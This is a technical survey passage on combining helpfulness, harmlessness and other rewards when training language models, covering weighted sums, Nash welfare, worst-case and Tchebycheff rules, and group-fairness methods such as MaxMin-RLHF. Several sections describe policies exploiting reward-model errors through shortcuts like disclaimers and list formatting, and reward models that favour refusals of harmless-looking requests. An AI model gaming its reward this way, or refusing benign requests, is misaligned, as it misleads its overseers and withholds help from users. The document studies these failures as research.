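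The target also stays the same when the front moves. Suppose a better model makes harmlessness easier to achieve, so the front becomes h² + s² = 1. The worst-case objective now selects (0.707, 0.707), which improves both scores. The old weights (0.2, 0.8) select (0.243, 0.970), so helpfulness falls from 0.447 to 0.243.

Whether that is a mistake depends on why the developer chose those weights. If a point of harmlessness is worth four points of helpfulness, the new result is the right one, and the worst-case objective gives up too much harmlessness. If the developer chose the weights only because they balanced the old model's scores, the developer needs to choose new ones. A stated welfare function makes the developer's intention explicit, but it still requires comparable scores and a defensible p.

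### Why evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced outcomes

Some developers would rather see a range of policies before choosing one. The usual way is to train at evenly spaced weights, but the results often bunch together. Jiang and colleagues, in the SURF paper, explain this by calculating how fast the penalised scores move along the front as the weight changes. For a single prompt and two objectives, with weight w on the first, the speed is

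(1/β) · √(w² + (1 − w)²) · variance of (r₁ − r₂),

where the variance is over the policy's responses. The scores move quickly while the policy still divides its probability between responses that favour different objectives. Once it almost always gives the same kind of response, the variance is tiny and further changes in the weight do little.

In the example with scores of (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2), the speed at β = 0.1 is about 24 times higher at w = 0.5 than at w = 0.9. Of 11 evenly spaced weights from 0 to 1, only the five from 0.3 to 0.7 give both actions a probability above 5%. Each of the other six produces a policy that nearly always takes one of the two actions.

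SURF corrects the spacing as it trains. It starts with evenly spaced weights, trains for a while, and measures the distances between neighbouring policies' scores. It uses these distances to estimate how far along the front each weight leads, then chooses new weights that should divide the front into equal lengths. It continues training the existing models with the new weights and repeats the process. The method can use a weighted sum only where the front is convex, so Jiang and colleagues used Tchebycheff scalarisation for two test problems with non-convex fronts.

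They also tested SURF on summaries of Reddit posts, using a language model with half a billion parameters and separate rewards for quality and factual accuracy. With the same amount of training, the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring policies was 30% of the average gap for SURF and 65% for evenly spaced weights. SURF's front also covered a slightly larger area (4.03 compared with 3.76), but this difference was smaller than the variation between the 64-prompt evaluation batches.

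## Training directly on a non-linear reward

The simplest way to train with a non-linear aggregation function is to change only the reward. The policy writes a response, each reward model scores it, the function combines the scores into one number, and an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm such as PPO trains on that number. Such algorithms never differentiate the reward, so the function can have kinks, jumps or if-then conditions.

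### The safety switch in Llama 2

Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models with an if-then rule. *Llama 2* (2023) describes two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, whose scores run from 0 to 1. The combined score of a response is

- the safety score, if the prompt carries a tag for requests that might elicit unsafe responses, or if the safety score is below 0.15;
- the helpfulness score, otherwise.

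Before PPO uses the result, it is mapped back onto an unbounded scale with a logit function and then standardised. Meta found that this made training more stable and helped balance the reward against the KL penalty.

The rule can handle the nerve-agent request, on which both Nash welfare and the worst-case objective failed. On a tagged prompt, the reward depends only on safety, so a refusal scores higher than a full answer even though its helpfulness score is zero. On other prompts, the rule relies on the threshold to flag unsafe responses. When Meta tested the threshold on safety data, 89% of the responses it flagged were unsafe, but it flagged only 55% of the unsafe responses. An unsafe response that it misses on an untagged prompt receives its full helpfulness score.

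Because of the jump at the threshold, a small improvement in safety can sharply raise the combined score or even lower it. Suppose a response to an untagged prompt scores 0.8 for helpfulness. If its safety score rises from 0.14 to 0.16, its combined score rises from 0.14 to 0.8, and further gains in safety have no effect. If its helpfulness is only 0.05, the same improvement in safety lowers the combined score from 0.14 to 0.05. A power mean never falls when one of the scores improves.

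On tagged prompts, the rule does not directly reward helpfulness, so a curt refusal and a tactful one can receive the same reward. Meta's safety model may reduce this problem, because a tenth of its training data came from helpfulness comparisons. Meta found that including these comparisons especially improved the model's accuracy on pairs where both responses were safe.

The precision and recall figures measure how well the threshold works as a filter, but they don't show whether the rule trained a better model than a weighted sum would have. Not all later developers have followed Meta's approach. Lu and Jiang cite the 2025 report on the Kimi models as an example of combining objectives with fixed weights.

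### The probability of being good on every count

Wang and colleagues derive their reward from the goal of training a policy whose responses are good on every quality. They call a response good on a quality if a rater would prefer it, on that quality, to a reference response. The derivation has four steps.

1. Take the reference policy and keep only the responses that are good on every count. By Bayes' rule, the probability of response y is then proportional to π_ref(y | x) · P(all good | x, y). Raising the last factor to the power 1/β controls how strongly the goal changes the policy.
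2. The best policy for a reward u is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(u/β). The two expressions match if u = log P(all good | x, y).
3. Assume that, for a given prompt and response, the judgement on each quality is independent of the judgements on the others. P(all good) is then the product of the separate probabilities, and its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms.
4. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of beating the reference on quality i is σ(rᵢ − rᵢ^ref), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) and rᵢ^ref is the reference response's score.

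The reward is therefore

u = log σ(r₁ − r₁^ref) + … + log σ(r_m − r_m^ref).

The independence assumption concerns only the judgements of one fixed response, so it allows helpful responses to be more harmful on the whole. But it can still fail. Suppose half of raters would call a medical answer helpful and half would call it harmless. If the judgements are independent, 25% of raters would approve of it on both counts. But if the half who take the question as sincere approve on both counts and the other half on neither, the figure is 50%. The separate reward models can't distinguish these cases.

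For two objectives, P(all good) is the square of equally weighted Nash welfare computed on probabilities instead of raw scores, so the transformation ranks responses as that Nash welfare would. Probabilities are always positive, so no score needs clipping at zero. The transformation also limits the pressure to improve a failing objective. The slope of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), so a small gain in a raw score is multiplied by 0.9 when the response has a 10% chance of beating the reference and by 0.01 when it has a 99% chance. This slope never exceeds 1, whereas the slope of Nash welfare on raw scores grows without limit as a score approaches zero.

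Wang and colleagues give an example with two responses, here applied to helpfulness and harmlessness:

| Response | Beats the reference on helpfulness | Beats the reference on harmlessness | Sum of raw rewards above the references | Good on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 90% | 90% | 4.39 | 81% |
| Lopsided | 45% | 99% | 4.39 | 45% |

With β = 1, training on the raw sum leaves the relative probability of the two responses unchanged. Training on the transformed sum multiplies the ratio of the balanced response's probability to the lopsided one's by 1.8.

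The product formula from the first section applies again because the transformed rewards are added together. A developer could train one policy on each transformed reward and multiply the policies together, adjusting β for the number of objectives. Among rules that are non-linear in the raw scores, the formula fails only for those that can't be written as a sum with one term per objective, such as the worst-case objective.

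### Testing the log-sigmoid reward

Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness data, with reward models of 220 million parameters. Their baseline was a weighted sum with a helpfulness weight of 0.6, the best of the weights they tried from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. They raised the transformed reward's helpfulness reference to the estimated 75th percentile of the original model's scores on each prompt, to match the baseline's emphasis on helpfulness.

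A larger reward model, not used in training, then scored the responses. A response won if it beat the original model's median score on both qualities. Training on the transformed reward produced more wins than training on the best weighted sum at every level of KL divergence. Because the comparison holds the divergence fixed, the difference can't come from a weaker penalty, the possibility that the first section raised about non-linear rules.

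The advantage has two sources. When the policy stays close to the original model, it has little room to exploit errors in the reward models, so Wang and colleagues attribute the gain there to better balance between the objectives. They found the same gain without training, when they drew up to 191 responses from the original model and kept the one with the highest combined reward. Further from the original model, the weighted-sum baseline deteriorated as its policy learned to exploit the reward models, and the gap widened.

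The second effect is that policies rely less on shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a therapist or lawyer. Wang and colleagues found these shortcuts were less common with transformed rewards than with raw rewards, because the transformed reward increases little when an already high score rises further. This effect doesn't depend on combining objectives, since the transformation also helped when they trained on helpfulness or harmlessness alone.

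The choice of reference mattered a lot. In a test on helpfulness, applying the log-sigmoid with a reference of zero for every prompt did worse than using the raw reward. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected, because subtracting the same constant from all of a prompt's rewards doesn't change the best policy.

The evaluation favours the transformation because it counts a response as a win only if the response does well on both helpfulness and harmlessness, which is close to what training on the transformed reward optimises. A user who would accept a slightly less harmless answer for a much more helpful one might prefer the baseline. The judging model was also trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may share some of their errors.

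### Diminishing returns above a threshold

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow from the economics of consumption. Economists often assume that more of a good is always better, but that each extra unit adds less, until further units add almost nothing. They also assume that the first units are enormously valuable to someone who has none. These are known as the Inada conditions. The proposed transformation of a reward r is

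- U(r − τ + 1), if r is above the threshold τ;
- k(r − τ), if r is at or below it,

where U(c) = (c^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), or log c when γ = 1. A higher γ makes returns diminish faster above the threshold, and a higher k makes the penalty steeper below it. The power 1 − γ plays the role of p in the power mean, so γ = 0 leaves scores above the threshold linear and γ = 1 gives the logarithm behind Nash welfare.

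The straight line below the threshold allows negative scores and still rewards a bad response more than a worse one. But it does not satisfy the last Inada condition, because its slope never exceeds k, however low the score falls.

The experiment used Gemma 2B, a small Google model, for both the policy and the reward models. Maura-Rivero and colleagues transformed only the harmlessness reward and added the raw helpfulness reward to it. After a small search they chose τ = 0, k = 2 and γ = 1. Harmlessness scores of −3, 0 and 3 then become −6, 0 and 1.39. The baseline was the plain sum of the two raw rewards, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model compared the responses. Its judgements work out as follows:

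| Transformation of harmlessness | Harmlessness: wins, losses, ties against the plain sum | Helpfulness: wins, losses, ties against the plain sum |
|---|---|---|
| Steeper penalty and diminishing returns (k = 2, γ = 1) | 34%, 11%, 55% | 42%, 39%, 19% |
| Diminishing returns only (k = 1, γ = 1) | 16%, 2%, 82% | 4%, 51%, 45% |
| Steeper penalty only (k = 2, γ = 0) | 31%, 17%, 52% | 50%, 34%, 16% |

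The chosen version improved harmlessness without a clear loss of helpfulness. Its responses also looked better. For example, when asked for ideas about what makes up a culture besides food, the baseline model gave none and added a disclaimer that it was not a doctor, while the model trained with the transformation gave an answer about community, religion and family.

The table gives weaker support for diminishing returns. The steeper penalty alone did nearly as well on harmlessness and better on helpfulness. This penalty doubles the weight of harmlessness whenever the score is negative, so the obvious comparison is with a weighted sum that always doubles it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared their method only with an equally weighted sum, although they tuned their own parameters.

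The middle row is also puzzling. With k = 1 and γ = 1, a gain in harmlessness never counts for more than in the plain sum, so the model should have become less cautious. Instead it often avoided answering, which explains the sharp drop in helpfulness. Differences between training runs may partly explain this, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge that the method is somewhat sensitive to its settings.

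The improvement may also depend on this particular reward model's zero point for each prompt, because a single threshold τ ignores the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores. The fixed zero that did badly with the log-sigmoid reward ignores the same constant.

### Seven functions with similar results

Williams (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback*, ran a broader comparison. GPT-3.5-Turbo compared pairs of responses on about a dozen principles, including factuality, toxicity and conciseness, and each principle got its own preference model. PPO then trained language models on a combination of the scores. Williams considered seven combinations:

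| Function | Reward |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Scores times weights fitted to human preference data |
| Worst case | The lowest score |
| Soft worst case | An average in which a score r has weight proportional to exp(−r/T) |
| Variance penalty | The average minus λ times the variance of the scores |
| Lower quantile | The one-third quantile of the scores |
| Median | The middle score |
| Nash welfare | The nth root of the product of n scores |

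Before training any language model, Williams tested the preference models by checking how often their combined score picked the response that people had preferred. This test excluded the variance penalty. The other six functions were all more accurate than a single preference model trained on overall judgements, and about as accurate as one another. Williams then trained GPT-2-medium, a model from 2019, with the different functions and asked GPT-4-Turbo to choose between the results. Every function beat the single preference model, but the differences between functions were "indistinguishable from noise".

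Williams calls this surprising, and notes that Bakker and colleagues saw different welfare functions behave alike in 2022, in a rather different setting. One possible reason is that good responses tend to do well on several principles. If one response is better on nearly all of them, all seven functions will usually score it higher. Their rankings differ mainly for responses that do well on some principles and badly on others, and such responses may have been rare.

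The test was also poorly suited to detecting differences in how well the models balanced the principles. GPT-4-Turbo gave one overall verdict on each pair, so a model that was less toxic but also less detailed could have won just as often as its rival. Separate verdicts on each principle would have shown whether the worst-case rule improved results on the weakest one. GPT-2-medium may also be too limited to respond to such fine distinctions in the reward.

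Two of the functions have a flaw that did not show up in the experiment. Williams requires the reward to always move in the same direction as any one score rises, but the soft worst case and the variance penalty can violate this. With T = 0.1, the soft worst case gives 0.107 to a response that scores (0.5, 0.1) and only 0.100 to one that scores (0.9, 0.1). With λ = 2, the variance penalty gives the same two responses 0.22 and 0.18. Both functions can therefore train a model to be less helpful because it is not harmless enough. The power means and the smooth Tchebycheff function avoid this problem.

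### Tchebycheff training of language models

Li, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, use Tchebycheff scalarisation to train a small part of a language model. They start from existing models, each trained for one objective. From each model they extract an adapter, a compact set of weights that captures most of what the model learned, and they merge the original models to make further adapters for mixed preferences. They train only the routers, small networks that set how much each adapter contributes for a given input.

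For objective weights λᵢ and reference levels zᵢ, the routers should maximise the lowest value of λᵢ(Rᵢ − zᵢ), where Rᵢ is the average reward for objective i. As with other uses of Tchebycheff scalarisation, the training pressure can jump from one objective to another, and Li and colleagues found that these jumps made reinforcement learning less robust. They therefore give every objective a weight wᵢ and update it at each step:

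log wᵢ increases by α · λᵢ(zᵢ − Rᵢ),

where α sets the speed. An objective far below its reference level gains weight relative to the others. For example, suppose two objectives with λᵢ = 0.5 stay 0.6 and 0.2 below their reference levels, and α = 1. If the weights start out equal, the worse objective has 55% of the total after one step and 88% after ten. PPO uses the weighted sum of the objectives' separate advantages.

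This method aggregates average rewards because its weights depend on them. Each training step uses an ordinary weighted sum, and the non-linear rule only determines how the weights change.

Li and colleagues report that linear scalarisation often drifted towards the ends of the Pareto front and became unstable or collapsed, while the Tchebycheff version trained stably and covered the whole front. This fits the earlier point about flat stretches of the front.

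The rest of their results are weaker evidence about the Tchebycheff rule, because most of the system consists of extracting and merging adapters. With a Llama 3.1 model of 8 billion parameters, the system scored best in 11 of 14 settings on two datasets that none of the compared methods had trained on. The three exceptions all combined objectives: helpfulness with harmlessness on both datasets, and all three objectives together on one of them. The purpose of the Tchebycheff rule is to balance objectives, so it should have helped most in these settings.

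Lu and Jiang trained whole models with the smooth version in their comparison of nine algorithms. On one small Qwen model, it gave slightly higher final accuracy in mathematics than their own method (0.44 compared with 0.42), but the responses were three to four times as long.

Other work develops the rule for reinforcement learning in general. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) rescales each objective by the lowest and highest returns seen so far, and places the ideal point just above the top of that range. The best achievable values therefore don't have to be known in advance, but the same behaviour earns a different reward whenever training produces a new extreme. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first restricts the choice to policies that satisfy safety constraints, then applies smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation among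 them. In theory, changing the weights can still reach every Pareto optimal policy within the safe set.

### When one score sets the reward

A worst-case rule uses only the lowest score and discards the others. Suppose three responses to a prompt score (0.9, 0.3), (0.5, 0.3) and (0.35, 0.3) for helpfulness and harmlessness. The worst-case rule gives each of them 0.3, so GRPO gets no learning signal from them. Nash welfare gives them 0.52, 0.39 and 0.32, so it still rewards helpfulness.

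Small differences in the lowest score cause the opposite problem. If the last response scored 0.31 for harmlessness, the worst-case rule would rank it first, despite its much lower helpfulness. GRPO's standardisation would then magnify that 0.01 difference. Helpfulness could keep falling until it became the lowest score, and training would then switch to raising it. The soft versions of the rule reduce this switching between objectives.

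Random errors in the reward models do more damage when there are many objectives. If a response has the same true quality on twelve objectives, and each score has an independent error of the same typical size, the lowest score mostly reflects which reward model had the most negative error. A slight improvement on one objective raises the expected lowest score by only a twelfth as much, the same as it raises the equally weighted average. But if the errors follow a normal distribution, the lowest score fluctuates about twice as much as the average, so training on the lowest score would need roughly four times as many samples as training on the average to detect the same improvement.

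Under the worst-case rule, systematic errors matter most in the reward model with the lowest score, because that score sets the reward. Tanwar and Atanasova's harmlessness-only reward models, for example, nearly always preferred a refusal when the request only looked dangerous. If harmlessness is the lowest score on such requests, the policy is trained on this mistake, and a high helpfulness score can't correct it. A policy can also exploit errors in the lowest-scoring model. If the harmlessness model overrates disclaimers, adding one raises the reward by the full increase in the harmlessness score, compared with half of it under an equally weighted sum.

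The worst-case rule, like a power mean with negative p, limits the damage from one extremely high score. The log-sigmoid and utility-inspired transformations protect against inflated scores by making high scores worth less. Neither approach protects against a reward model that underrates good responses.

### Retraining whenever the rule changes

The developer can't change the threshold, reference responses or exponent without training again. For the largest Llama 2 model, one iteration of PPO took about 330 seconds, and Meta ran 200 to 400 iterations, or roughly 18 to 37 hours on a large cluster for a single setting of the rule. Li and colleagues reduce the computation by training only the routers, which have about 8 million parameters in total, but a router for a new set of weights still has to be trained.

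Developers can rule out some candidate functions without training a policy on each one. They can sample many responses from the original model, select the ones each function scores highest, and ask people to compare them. If two functions nearly always give the highest score to the same response, training on them separately is unlikely to be worthwhile. But this test can't show how a policy will exploit a reward model after thousands of training steps, because all the responses come from the original model.

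## Worst-case and Nash objectives when the rewards belong to groups of people

Welfare functions came into preference training largely through work on disagreement between people, where each reward measures how much one person or group likes a response rather than how helpful or harmless it is.

### Choosing statements that a group can agree on

In an early case, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) tried to help small groups in the United Kingdom agree on political questions. Each of four or five participants wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, then used these opinions to write 16 statements that the group might accept. A reward model used each participant's opinion to predict how strongly they would agree with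 each statement. A welfare function combined the predictions for each statement into a score, and the participants saw the statement with the highest score. The welfare function was only used to choose among finished statements, so it could be changed without retraining.

When the welfare function was the plain average, participants preferred the chosen statements more than 70% of the time over those of a model that had only been prompted. A statement got at least mild agreement from everyone in 41% of the cases where the group had started out divided.

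A separate experiment compared the average with Nash welfare and the worst-case rule. Bakker and colleagues expected each function to choose the statements that scored highest on its own measure, so the worst-case rule should have produced the highest minimum rating. None of the functions showed this advantage. The only statistically significant difference was in the opposite direction, with statements chosen for their average having higher minimum ratings than those chosen by the worst-case rule.

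The paper's explanation is that choosing the highest average had already raised the lowest rating, so the functions had similar effects. The candidates may also have differed little, since Chinchilla generated them all as attempted compromises between the opinions it was given.

Another possible cause is that each participant's scores on a question include an arbitrary constant, because the reward model learned from choices between statements. If this constant makes one participant's score the lowest for every statement, the worst-case rule follows that participant's preferences. Bakker and colleagues assume "for simplicity" that scores are comparable between participants.

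### What one reward cannot represent

Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's comparisons and fits one reward model to them. Suppose 80% of raters choose response A over response B nine times out of ten, and the other 20% choose B over A nine times out of ten. In the pooled data, A wins 74% of the time, so the fitted reward for A is 1.05 higher than for B. Fitting each group separately would give a gap of 2.20, in favour of A for the majority and B for the minority. If the two responses start out equally likely and β = 0.1, the policy trained on the pooled reward gives A more than 99.99% of their combined probability, although a fifth of the raters strongly prefer B.

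Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a general version of this. They compare the reward a group gets from the pooled policy with what it would get from a policy trained for that group alone. The shortfall is at least a constant times

ε(1 − η)/β²,

where η is the group's share of the raters. With two groups, ε is the distance between their choice probabilities, which is 0.8 in the example. The proof sketch appears to give the square of ε(1 − η) instead, but the bound still grows as a group becomes smaller or more unusual.

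Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result for single-reward training. But any single policy, including one trained with the worst-case rule, must fall short for at least one of two groups that want different things. The problem specific to pooling is that the smaller group bears most of the shortfall.

### Learning the groups and training for the worst-off

MaxMin-RLHF does not need to know who belongs to which group. The developer chooses the number of groups, and the method then works as follows:

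1. Start with one reward model per group.
2. Assign each person to the reward model that gives their recorded choices the highest probability.
3. Refit each reward model to the comparisons of the people assigned to it, and repeat from step 2 until the assignments settle.
4. Measure each group's average reward under the current policy, and make one PPO update on the reward of the group with the lowest average, with the usual KL penalty. Repeat this step until training ends.

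Steps 2 and 3 are a form of expectation–maximisation, a standard method for fitting models with hidden categories. Step 4 has the same weakness as other worst-case rules, because the constants in the learned rewards help determine which group appears worst off.

The main experiments used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 simulated users with two opposing sets of preferences. When the groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times larger, the model predicted 72% of its choices but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

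The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, preferred each trained model's responses to the original model's. Group B is the minority in the last column.

| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF: A, B | Single reward, equal groups: A, B | Single reward, ten to one: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5%, 60.0% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
| Second | 54.5%, 56.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% |
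| Third | 57.8%, 55.6% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF did 10 to 15 points better for the minority than the ten-to-one model, with no visible loss for the majority. But the evaluation had only 50 prompts, so differences of two or three points mean little. The simulated users were also easy to separate, and after four rounds the method had put all of them in the right group. Grouping real people with overlapping tastes would be much harder.

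More importantly, every baseline used a single pooled reward. Chakraborty and colleagues did not test an equally weighted sum of the two learned group rewards, which would also stop the majority from outvoting the minority. The results therefore don't show whether the gain came from the worst-case rule or from learning separate rewards. *MPO* (2025) lists practical drawbacks of the method, including unstable training and the computation needed for several reward models.

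### A worst-case rule without reward models

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies the worst-case idea to DPO. Its method, GRPO, is unrelated to group relative policy optimization, which has the same acronym but uses "group" to mean a set of responses to one prompt.

Each group of people has its own comparisons and therefore its own DPO loss, which is low when the policy predicts that group's choices well. To minimise the highest of these losses, training gives more weight to groups with a high cumulative loss and scales the DPO updates accordingly.

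Unlike MaxMin-RLHF, the method adds a group label, such as a country's name, to the prompt. The policy can therefore answer each group differently, and groups with opposite preferences need not compromise. Ramesh and colleagues use the fact that the ideal policy is the same with or without the worst-case rule. The rule matters only because a real model has limited capacity and data, and may learn some groups' preferences less well than others'.

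Ramesh and colleagues tested a variant of the method on Gemma-2B with survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The model had to rank the most popular answer in each country above another answer chosen at random. Over five training runs, the worst-case version improved accuracy for the worst-served country and made the losses more even across countries. They acknowledge that this version has no significant advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn.

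A high loss can also mean that the members of a group disagree. If a group splits 60 to 40 on every comparison, its DPO loss cannot fall below 0.67 under any policy, whereas the minimum for a group that splits 95 to 5 is 0.20. The worst-case rule could keep adding weight to the first group even after the policy has fit that group's preferences as well as any policy can.

### A compromise hidden by pooled data

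Zhong and colleagues use an example with two parties and three options:

| Option | Reward for party 1 | Reward for party 2 | Average | Nash welfare | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Each party makes up half of the population. Under the Bradley–Terry model, members of party 1 choose A over B 62% of the time and members of party 2 do so 38% of the time, so A wins half of the pooled comparisons. The same is true of every other pair. A reward model fitted to the pooled data therefore gives all three options the same score, which doesn't identify B as the compromise.

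Finding B requires separate rewards, but a utilitarian developer who had them would still be indifferent, because the average is the same for all three options. Nash welfare and the worst-case rule both choose B, at least when the policy must pick a single option. If the policy can randomize, tossing a coin between A and C gives both parties the same average reward as B.

### Estimating many parties' rewards

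In the method of Zhong and colleagues, each comparison carries the name of the party that made it. A pretrained model describes every response with a list of d features, φ, and party m's reward is a weighted sum of them plus a constant:

R_m = θ_m · φ + C₀.

Learning d weights for each party would take a lot of data. Zhong and colleagues assume instead that θ_m = Uα_m, where all the parties share the matrix U and each α_m contains only r numbers, far fewer than d. Everyone's comparisons help to learn U. For example, r might be 3 if people's tastes differ mainly in how much they value formality, brevity and humour.

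With n comparisons per party and M parties, the bound on the squared error of each party's reward is proportional to

(r² + d r² log d / M + log M) / n,

leaving aside the chosen probability of failure. Learning each party separately gives roughly d/n. If d = 4,000, r = 3 and M = 1,000, sharing reduces the bound by a factor of about 13. With only three parties, the shared bound is worse than the separate one.

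To account for the remaining uncertainty, the method then keeps every reward function that fits a party's comparisons well enough. It scores each policy by the lowest welfare that any combination of these functions gives it, and chooses the policy with the highest score. This pessimism prevents the method from favouring a response merely because there is little data about it.

As the amount of data grows, the bound on the welfare lost through estimation errors shrinks at the same rate for the utilitarian, Nash and worst-case objectives. A developer who chooses a non-linear rule therefore need not expect to collect an order of magnitude more data. But the bounds leave out constant factors, and the result for Nash welfare depends on C₀, which must be large enough to keep every party's reward positive and avoid scores near zero, where small errors have a large effect on Nash welfare.

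Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that different values of C₀ can lead to different policies. Suppose one option gives two parties rewards of 1 and 0.2, and another gives both 0.5. The second option ranks higher under Nash welfare, by 0.50 to 0.45. After adding 1 to every reward, the first ranks higher, by 1.55 to 1.50. As C₀ grows, the Nash ranking approaches that of the plain average, so a larger constant gives less priority to the worse-off party.

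In a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters, the method came closer to the best possible Nash welfare than separate learning did. A single reward fitted to pooled data left a large gap that more comparisons did not close. The policy chosen for its Nash welfare also achieved a higher average reward than the pooled policy, and a higher reward for the worst-off party. Like the MaxMin-RLHF experiments, these results strongly support keeping the parties' rewards separate, but they don't compare one welfare function with another.

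### Gains from misreporting

These methods assume that people answer honestly. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when labellers choose their answers to influence the trained policy. A method is strategyproof if no labeller can get a better policy by misreporting, whatever the others do.

A slight variation on one of their examples shows the problem. Responses have two features. Labeller 1 cares only about the first and labeller 2 only about the second. Response a scores 0.5 on both features, while response b scores 0.75 on the first and 0 on the second. If both labellers answer honestly, the utilitarian rule chooses a because its average reward is higher, and the worst-case rule chooses a because its minimum reward is higher.

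Labeller 1 prefers b, and can get it by pretending to dislike the second feature. If labeller 1 answers as though each point of that feature lowered the reward by 1.1 points, labeller 1's apparent reward for a falls from 0.5 to −0.05. Response b then has the higher average (0.375 against 0.225) and the higher minimum (0 against −0.05). Labeller 1's true reward rises to 0.75, and labeller 2's falls to zero.

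Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor the utilitarian version of the method by Zhong and colleagues is strategyproof. They also construct a case for the utilitarian version in which a single dishonest labeller makes the result almost as bad as possible by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

A method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting their preferences. With k labellers, any such method achieves at most 1/k of the best average welfare in the worst case, or 10% with ten labellers. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one labeller or always choose between the same two options.

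Their remedy is to estimate each labeller's weight on every feature and use the median weights. A labeller who already wants more of a feature than the median can't raise the median by exaggerating. The method is approximately strategyproof if the policy can adjust each feature's average independently, which is a strong assumption for text. The method also comes close to the best average welfare when there are many labellers with plenty of data.

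However, the median gives up the protection that motivates a worst-case rule. If 80% of labellers give a feature a weight of 1 and 20% give it −1, the median is 1 and the minority has no influence. The median treats an honest minority with strong objections the same as a labeller who is exaggerating.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies a rule that picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. This leaves minorities some influence. The rule is also strategyproof, because it uses a person's answers only if it picks that person, so lying can't help. If everyone's reward is a weighted sum of known features, a single model can reproduce the lottery's expected effects. The paper also shows how to maximise average welfare while limiting the harm to any individual, and the worst-case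 rule is a special case of this approach.

### Results that apply to qualities

The results about pooling don't depend on who or what produced the comparisons. In a smaller experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, the "majority" preferred film reviews with positive sentiment and the "minority" preferred short ones. A sentiment classifier and the length of the text generated these preferences, so the experiment was about two qualities of a review. A small model trained on one reward, pooled from an 80 to 20 split between majority and minority, wrote positive but long reviews. The model trained with MaxMin-RLHF wrote reviews that were both positive and short.

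A minority's share is a fact about the population, but the developer chooses how many comparisons to collect for a quality such as harmlessness. The developer can correct an unwanted imbalance by training a separate reward model for each quality. The developer also doesn't need to discover hidden groups, because it already knows which question each rater answered.

The analysis by Zhong and colleagues also applies if each quality has its own comparisons and a reward of the assumed form. But sharing features between qualities helps little when a developer has only three or four, because the benefit depends on having many parties.

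Ramesh and colleagues suggest using topics such as helpfulness and harmlessness as groups. Their method would then train the model to predict both sets of choices equally well, which is reasonable when the two sets contain different kinds of prompts. It doesn't determine how to answer a borderline request on which the two qualities conflict. The model can give different countries different answers to the same question, but each answer has to be both helpful and harmless.

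Scores for two qualities are easier to compare than scores for two groups of people. A rater can judge whether a gain in harmlessness is worth a loss of helpfulness, because the rater experiences both. Nobody experiences the satisfaction of two groups, so the check proposed earlier, in which raters choose between responses with swapped scores, has no direct equivalent for groups. But the fairness argument for protecting the worst-off is stronger for groups, as explained earlier.

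Even when a reward represents an objective such as harmlessness rather than a group of people, the people who supply its data may have an interest in the outcome, and so a reason to misreport strategically. If one team provides the safety comparisons and another the helpfulness comparisons, each could exaggerate to pull the model toward its own objective. Under a worst-case rule, a team would gain the most influence by making its own objective appear to be doing worst.

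## Solving the non-linear problem as a series of weighted sums

A developer who trains directly on a non-linear reward has to retrain whenever the rule for combining the objectives changes. Xiong and Singh avoid this with a method called projection optimization. The developer specifies which average scores would be good enough, and the method repeatedly optimizes an ordinary weighted sum to move the policy towards them. If the developer already has one policy per objective, a decoding method such as MOD can approximate the best policy for each weighted sum without further training.

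### The target set

Let vᵢ be a policy's average reward for objective i, minus the KL penalty. For weights w₁, …, w_m, a power p and a level c, the target set contains every vector of non-negative scores for which

(w₁v₁^p + … + w_m v_m^p)^(1/p) ≥ c.

For the worst-case objective, this means every score is at least c. For Nash welfare with two equally weighted objectives, it means the product of the scores is at least c².

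When p is 1 or less, the target set is convex, so any mixture of two vectors in the set is also in the set. Every vector outside a closed convex set has exactly one nearest point in the set, called its projection.

Suppose a policy's average scores are (0.8, 0.2) for helpfulness and harmlessness, the objectives have equal weights, and c = 0.5. The projections are:

| Rule | Aggregate at (0.8, 0.2) | Nearest point in the target set | Direction of the gap, as weights |
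|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 0.50 | Already in the set | None |
| p = 0.5 | 0.45 | (0.83, 0.25) | (0.36, 0.64) |
| Nash welfare | 0.40 | (0.84, 0.30) | (0.26, 0.74) |
| Worst case | 0.20 | (0.80, 0.50) | (0, 1) |

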